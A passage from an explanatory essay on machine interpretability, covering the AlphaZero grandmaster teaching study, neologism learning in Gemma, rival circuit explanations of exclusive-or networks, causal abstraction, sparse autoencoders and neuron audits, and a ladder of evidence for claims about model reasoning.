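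The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded AlphaZero's activations on 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its direction more accurately from the main patterns in the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Because the filter measures only what appears in people's games, an idea that grandmasters know but rarely play could pass.

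### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach 13 of these concepts to four of the world's best players, all of whom had held a world championship title. Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, usually attempting four puzzles per concept before the lesson and four new ones afterwards. The lesson showed them AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the first set of puzzles. Nobody named the concepts or told the players which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

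| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **Total** | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If rises and falls had been equally likely, at least eight of the ten scores that changed would have risen about 5% of the time. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error (a measure of how much the average might vary by chance) of 0.12. But if we treat the 13 concepts as the sample, eight rises and two falls in whole numbers of puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is probably real, but less certain than their standard error would imply. They call the study a proof of concept.

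In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, which tempted Black to drive it back with a pawn, and then retreated it to the same square. This seemingly pointless detour weakens the defence of Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn's advance. The grandmaster called the detour "clever", and went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

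Every part of this plan is familiar to strong players, including the use of a bishop to provoke a weakness. The way AlphaZero combined the parts surprised the grandmaster. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero gives less weight to the value of the pieces than people do and moves more readily from one side of the board to the other. They also admit that it isn't clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common in AlphaZero's internal representation.

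*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a grandmaster who didn't seem to learn the concept of playing for space while behind in material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson, but in a later one rejected its pawn advance because Black seemed able to keep the extra material. The concept may be hard, or four examples may be too few to teach it. In other puzzles after the lesson, the grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one, so their scores may understate what they learned.

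### Whether the missing control group matters

The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the particular concepts. The puzzles after the lesson may have been easier, although the researchers assigned them at random. The lesson may also have primed the players to look for quiet, counterintuitive moves in general. Schut and colleagues reply that players at this level already look for such moves. That is plausible, but the players were asked to match AlphaZero's choices, and seeing 12 to 16 examples of its style could have helped them do that even if they learned no specific concept.

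The study had no control group of people who studied AlphaZero's continuations for unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test. The researchers made nearly the same comparison with the student networks, where concept-specific examples worked better, but not with people. The missing control group matters a great deal for the claim that a direction in AlphaZero's activations corresponds to a concept people can acquire. It matters less for the claim that grandmasters can learn something from AlphaZero, since learning its general style would also count.

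*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test, in which people predict whether a machine concept applies to new examples. In the chess study, the researchers could have mixed puzzles from two concepts and asked the grandmasters to sort them by concept. A grandmaster who had learned to play more like AlphaZero without learning the concepts would choose better moves but might sort the puzzles no better than before.

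### New words for models

Chess players can learn a machine's concepts from positions, but most of what language models do isn't a puzzle with a best move. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for machine concepts, arguing that a familiar label encourages researchers to assume that a model's concept matches their own. If researchers call a neuron "the sentiment neuron", they may overlook how it differs from what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that its meaning is still an open question.

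One objection is that people can already describe anything with enough existing words. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description may always be possible, but argue that it would be too cumbersome to use, like having to define "house" every time one mentions a house. This is a good argument for new words, but on this view they mainly make communication easier, and the concepts may still be translatable into existing words.

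Their method adds a word to a model's vocabulary and trains only that word's vector. They tested it on Google's Gemma. To capture what Gemma rates as a good response, they had it write several responses to each request and score them, then trained a new word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. When they used the word to ask for "extremely" good responses in this sense, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. A request for a tiramisu recipe produced effusive, richly worded text in the first case and a refusal in the second, a difference people can describe without a new word.

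In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven properties of Gemma's responses, such as flattery, brevity and wrong answers. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual responses and the training examples. They also asked Gemma to describe each word, then used the description in its place. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap, although nobody had trained Gemma to describe the words.

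In one of the exceptions, a word that made Gemma use "like" far more often closed the whole gap, but Gemma's description of the word closed only 32% of it. Researchers could locate a vector and show that it changed the model's behaviour, while the model mostly failed to describe it. This case nearly meets all three criteria for a xeno-representation, even though anyone can understand the instruction to say "like" a lot.

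Another word made Gemma answer in a single sentence. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of that word, its list included "lack". They then asked for "a lack answer", and the average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, the median fell from 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity, though they didn't test whether people asked for a lack answer would also keep it short. This use of the word is unexpected, but brevity is a familiar concept.

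One experiment came closer to an unfamiliar concept by teaching a model a word for responses to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. The definition fits in one sentence, but a person comparing two answers often couldn't tell which one it applied to. However, no one tried to teach the word to people.

### Unnamed, hard to learn or impossible to learn

Concepts can be unfamiliar to different degrees, and some merely lack a name. People recognised the habit of scrolling through bad news before anyone called it doomscrolling, and they understood the word as soon as they heard it. Many models probably contain unnamed concepts like this. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies, and counts a neuron as a machine-only concept if its set has no human label. Machine-only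 concepts are easy to find by that standard, but it also includes accidental mixtures of inputs that nobody would want to name.

Other concepts require examples and practice before people can apply them. The AlphaZero study is the best evidence that machines have such concepts, but it is tentative because it had few players and no control group. It also concerns a chess program that learned without human examples. No comparable study has shown people learning a new concept from a language model.

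Nobody has observed a machine concept that people cannot learn. The AlphaZero study was not designed to find one, because its teachability filter would have removed any concept that the student network couldn't learn, along with many candidates that were probably noise or fitted only one position. Davidson's argument against wholly untranslatable schemes doesn't rule out such a concept, because people could be unable to learn one concept in a system they otherwise understood.

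It would also be hard to prove that people can't learn a concept. Anyone with a computer can apply a direction of 8,192 numbers by multiplying and adding, so the claim has to be about what people can do unaided. Even then, people might fail only because they can't remember all the parts of the concept, such as a weighted sum of a thousand unrelated details, and not because it involves an idea they couldn't grasp.

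Failing to teach people a concept would be stronger evidence that they can't learn it if many people tried, with plenty of time and good teachers, and if the same methods taught them familiar concepts of similar complexity. Researchers could also give the same examples to a second network. If the network learned to apply the concept to new cases and people didn't, the examples must have contained enough information, so the failure would be due to the people.

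## When several explanations fit the same network

Teaching people a machine's concept only makes sense if researchers have found the right internal state and understood what it does. It is hard to be sure of either, even when they can inspect every weight, as the two interpretations of the card-shuffling networks showed. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if ideal data would leave only one possible value for it. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests researchers use.

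### Thousands of readings of exclusive-or

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes exclusive-or, which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One method is to check that at least one input is 1 (OR) but not both (AND). Another is to check for "first but not second" and for "second but not first", and return 1 if either is true.

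A toy example shows how one network can have several readings. Suppose the last two neurons of a network, u and v, have these activations, and the network answers 1 if 3u − 2v is above 0.5:

| Inputs | u | v | 3u − 2v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0 and one 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

We could say that u computes OR, if we count activations above a threshold of 0.5 as true, and that v computes AND, with a threshold of 2. We could also say that u computes AND, with a threshold of 1.5, and that v computes OR, with a threshold of 0.5. Both readings fit every row, and in both, the network outputs 1 when OR is true and AND is false.

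We can distinguish the two explanations by changing v's activation. When one input is 0 and the other is 1, v's activation is 1. We replace it with 3, the value it has when both inputs are 1. If v computes AND, this switches AND on, and the answer should become 0. If v computes OR, it was already on, and the answer should stay at 1. The output falls to 3 − 6 = −3, so the network answers 0, as the AND explanation predicts.

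Méloux and colleagues' network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed exclusive-or perfectly. They then listed the ways of reading each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

These readings did not have to pass an intervention like the one on v. Interventions are a stricter test, but they can also leave more than one explanation. In a separate search that used interventions, the researchers started from two algorithms for exclusive-or and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

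The totals somewhat overstate the problem. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, a difference that matters for repairing the network but not for judging whether it reasons like a person. Their finding that different algorithms also fit the same network is more serious.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates. That is mildly encouraging for language models, which use the same weights for many tasks, but no one can list all the explanations of a language model to check whether the same is true of them.

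Choosing the simplest explanation did not single one out either. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists accept something similar, since Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network could also accept having several explanations. But this is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether the network's method is human, if one surviving explanation is a method people use and another is not.

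### Matching a network to an algorithm

The search that started from algorithms relied on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model accurately describes a more complicated one. Researchers write the proposed algorithm as a set of variables and map the network's activations to those variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always lead to the same answer.

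Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The solver sees two pairs of pictures and must say whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" for two diamonds and two smiling faces, because the pictures match within each pair. It is also "yes" for a diamond with a circle and a smile with a frown, because the pictures differ within each pair. An obvious algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for the second, and then compares the two variables.

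To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers can show it two diamonds and two smiling faces. They then replace the activations that supposedly represent whether the second pair matches with those from a run in which the faces differed. The network's answer should change from "yes" to "no". They repeat such swaps with many inputs and report how often the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's.

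Geiger and his co-authors had earlier trained a network on this task and found no groups of neurons that matched the two variables. They found a match after rotating the activations, which means describing them along new axes. For example, if one neuron holds p + q and another holds p − q, neither holds p, but half their sum equals p. A researcher can change p and leave q alone by changing both neurons by the same amount.

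### Any algorithm can fit any network

A rotation is a simple mapping, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows very complicated ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the mapping, almost any algorithm for a task matches almost any network that performs it. Their theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts can;
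- different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer;
- some set of activations in each layer leads to each possible answer;
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network gives the right answers.

They argue that these assumptions are reasonable for modern networks, though some may fail in particular cases.

The theorem holds because each input produces different activations. A complicated enough mapping can therefore identify the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would answer after a swap, and choose activations that make the network give that answer. The mapping then does the reasoning attributed to the network, much as the person who filled in the table of sums had done all the adding.

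Sutter and colleagues also tried this with language models. After a sentence that introduces Juana and Kristi, for example, a model has to continue "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. The researchers used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights, and only the larger ones had learned the task. When the mapping was a neural network of several layers, the algorithm perfectly matched models of every size before training, when their weights were still random. With a linear mapping, the match was nearly perfect only for the fully trained 410-million-weight model.

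A random network can't complete the sentence, so a perfect match with one is clearly an artefact of the mapping. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle anticipated this problem decades ago. They argued that saying a system runs a program becomes trivial if we can pair the system's physical states with the program's states however we like. The same problem is a reason to limit charity in interpretation, because an interpreter who can give words any meaning can make a speaker agree with anything.

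### What justifies restricting the mapping

The natural response is to allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones, but this restriction needs a justification beyond convenience. Sutter and colleagues find linear mappings intuitively appealing because the linear scores roughly tracked the model's progress in learning the task, but they admit that they have no argument to support this intuition. Even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the mappings may have added something the model hadn't learned.

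One reason to favour linear mappings is that the next layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of its input, so it can use a variable that a weighted sum can extract. If extracting a variable takes an eight-layer network, the next layer probably can't use it directly. This doesn't guarantee that every variable is represented linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that encode a symbol's position in a sequence by the size of a vector rather than its direction, and Claude 3.5 Haiku represents its count of characters along a curve rather than a straight line.

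Geiger and colleagues offer a different justification, based on prediction. They accept that even a contrived mapping lets researchers control the network, and that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but they deny that this explains much. If a child solves the puzzle by comparing two judgments of sameness, and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should also be able to solve it with arrows. A mapping fitted only to faces gives no reason to expect that the network could do the same.

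The second justification is better because researchers can test it. They can fit a mapping on some inputs, then check whether the same mapping works on others. When Sutter and colleagues tested their mapping on names it had not been fitted to, the match no longer held. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite work in which linear mappings helped predict how models would handle new versions of a task. They expect the right restriction to differ between kinds of system, so a mapping suited to transformers may not suit brains.

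### Interpretable features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders face a similar problem, because people can often label the features an autoencoder finds even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread.

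They scored the features with a common automatic method. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes an explanation of it. It then reads new passages with some tokens highlighted and uses the explanation to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. In the largest Pythia model, features from the trained and random versions scored about equally well, though the trained version did better among the smallest models. When the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance, so the test can detect a complete lack of structure.

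The structure in the random models probably comes from the text. A model with random weights can still start from the same vector each time it processes the word "dog", and every layer transforms that vector by the same rules, so a feature can respond only to "dog". "Active on the word dog" then explains that feature very well, but it doesn't describe anything the model learned.

Heap and colleagues could tell the trained models from the random ones by how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. They measured this as entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature active only on "dog" and 2 bits for one equally active on four tokens. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, and was generally lower in the random models. The researchers claim only that average scores can't show that autoencoders have found learned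 features in trained models, not that autoencoders fail to find them.

If a random network also yields features with good English labels, a high proportion of such features in a trained model is not evidence that the model shares our concepts. Researchers would have to show that training produced those features and that the model uses them.

### How the dictionary's size changes the concepts

The features also depend on how many entries researchers allow in the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, for the same layer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

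Researchers moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and measured how well the result reproduced the model's activations. Some features improved the reproduction, so they carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", which had no close counterpart in the dictionary with 768. Other features made the reproduction worse because they repeated information the smaller dictionary already had.

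Larger dictionaries can combine concepts as well as divide them more finely. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, so that a blue square activates both "blue" and "square". A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only "blue square". Training rewards the autoencoder for using few features at a time, so it favours the nine combined features even if the network itself handles colour and shape separately.

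Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The parts it found resembled the features of smaller dictionaries but accounted for about 55% of the variation in the original directions, so the original features were not just sums of simpler ones.

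Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they recommend choosing a size to suit the task. That is sensible for practical work, but it weakens claims about how a model divides up the world. The dictionaries can't settle whether GPT-2 has a concept of Einstein or only the concepts that make it up, because the answer changes with the dictionary size the researchers choose. Likewise, a feature that nobody can name could be an odd combination that a dictionary of another size would split.

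### The dispute over neurons

Researchers turned to these dictionaries because individual neurons seemed too confusing. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", citing a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Two pieces of work from 2026 suggest that this view was too pessimistic.

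Arora and colleagues asked how many neurons in Llama 3.1-8B are needed to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". They kept a small set of neurons, fixed the rest at their average activations, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb form survived:

faithfulness = (preference with the set − preference with no neurons) / (full preference − preference with no neurons)

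Here "no neurons" means that every neuron is fixed at its average. If the right form leads by 5 points in the full model, by 1 point with no neurons and by 4.8 points with the set, faithfulness is (4.8 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.95. About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score, and removing them eliminated nearly all of the model's preference for the right form. These circuits were about as small as those made of autoencoder features.

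Earlier comparisons favoured features over neurons partly because researchers measured a feed-forward block's output, after a further set of weights had mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about a hundred times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's influence closed most of the remaining gap with features. Neurons are also part of the model itself, so using them avoids the reconstruction errors that complicate attribution graphs.

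*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay by Nick Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports preliminary audits of neurons in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The audits treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of these had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it studied, even by its most lenient measure. Cammarata attributes the change to newer models and better tools.

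On this view, much of what looked like a random mixture comes from how neurons develop. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its inputs had nothing in common. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements, without making it larger or changing its data, and found that at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

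These results are less conclusive about how models reason. Arora and colleagues' circuits show which neurons matter for agreement, but finding a small circuit doesn't yet explain what each neuron does. They used sentences that followed a few simple templates, and they held attention fixed when estimating influence, so their estimates don't explain why information moved between words. Cammarata stresses that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and these could count as one topic or three.

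Even when each neuron is easy to interpret, several neurons together can represent something that no single one does. In Geiger and colleagues' network, the variables for sameness appeared only after a rotation of the network's activations. A person could label every neuron in such a network and still miss the variable that explains its answers. Even so, the new work is a good reason to suspect that neural networks seemed strange partly because of the tools used to study them.

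### McDermott's warning

A good label can also mislead. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised his fellow AI researchers for a habit he called wishful mnemonics. Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics* describes this as giving parts of a program names like UNDERSTAND, GOAL or BELIEVE without evidence that they do what the names suggest. Readers may then think the program understands because one of its parts is called UNDERSTAND.

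Researchers who label a feature "planning" or "deception" are naming something they found, not something they wrote as a programmer would, and they often choose the name after reading a few dozen passages in which the feature was active. To avoid being misled by the name, they can replace it with a number and check what the evidence still supports. For example, an experiment might show that adding feature 4,071 at a line break changes the last word of the next line. Saying that the model plans its rhymes is an interpretation of that result, and it needs further evidence, such as earlier words in the line changing to suit the new ending. Haiku's couplets provided some of that evidence.

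The warning applies equally to names that make a model sound strange. Calling a layer "alien" because a probe failed there, or calling an unlabelled feature "a concept beyond human thought", goes beyond what the experiment showed.

### A ladder of evidence

How much researchers can say about a model's reasoning depends on which tests their explanation has passed. The table lists these tests from weakest to strongest, with the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas as an example.

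| What researchers show | For the Dallas question | What they can then say |
|---|---|---|
| They can decode a property | A probe finds "Texas" in the activations | The model has this information |
| The model uses it | Removing that state makes "Austin" less likely | The state contributes to the answer |
| Changing it has the predicted effect | Swapping Texas for California gives "Sacramento" | The state serves as a step about Texas in this piece of reasoning |
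| The account predicts new cases | The same kind of swap works for cities that played no part in finding the state | The model has a general method for questions like this |
| They exclude rival accounts | No memorised link or other method would give the same results | The model uses this method and not the others considered |

Decoding provides the weakest evidence about reasoning. A probe could recover which word a network with random weights had just read, although such a network doesn't reason about anything. Showing that the model uses a state is stronger evidence, but a state can affect an answer without being part of any reasoning, just as an overheated chip can.

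When changing an internal state has the effects researchers predicted, that is the first real evidence that the state stands for something. Geiger and colleagues require that the state carry information about the thing, that the system use that information, and that the state can be wrong. When researchers replace Texas with California, the internal state is wrong about Dallas, and "Sacramento" is the expected mistake. But Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough mapping can produce predicted effects even in a network that has learned nothing. Such effects are therefore much stronger evidence when researchers have fixed a simple mapping in advance.

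Testing an explanation on new cases guards against this kind of overfitting and shows how far a method extends. The coset explanation of the shuffling networks gained support this way when it correctly predicted that changing the neurons would improve the networks. But a serious rival explanation remained, so excluding rivals is a separate test. Researchers can only exclude the rivals they have thought of, and they have seldom tried to exclude any in large models.

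Researchers can sometimes tell whether a model reasons like a person without settling on a single explanation of how it works. They need only rule out the human method, or show that every remaining explanation includes the same non-human step. For example, GPT-J's mistakes in addition don't follow the pattern that forgotten carries would produce. This is evidence against column addition, whether GPT-J's method involves rotating circles, a collection of rules, or both. But if a network could be either following individual cards or multiplying matrices, and only one of those is a method people would use, the evidence doesn't yet show whether the network reasons like a person.
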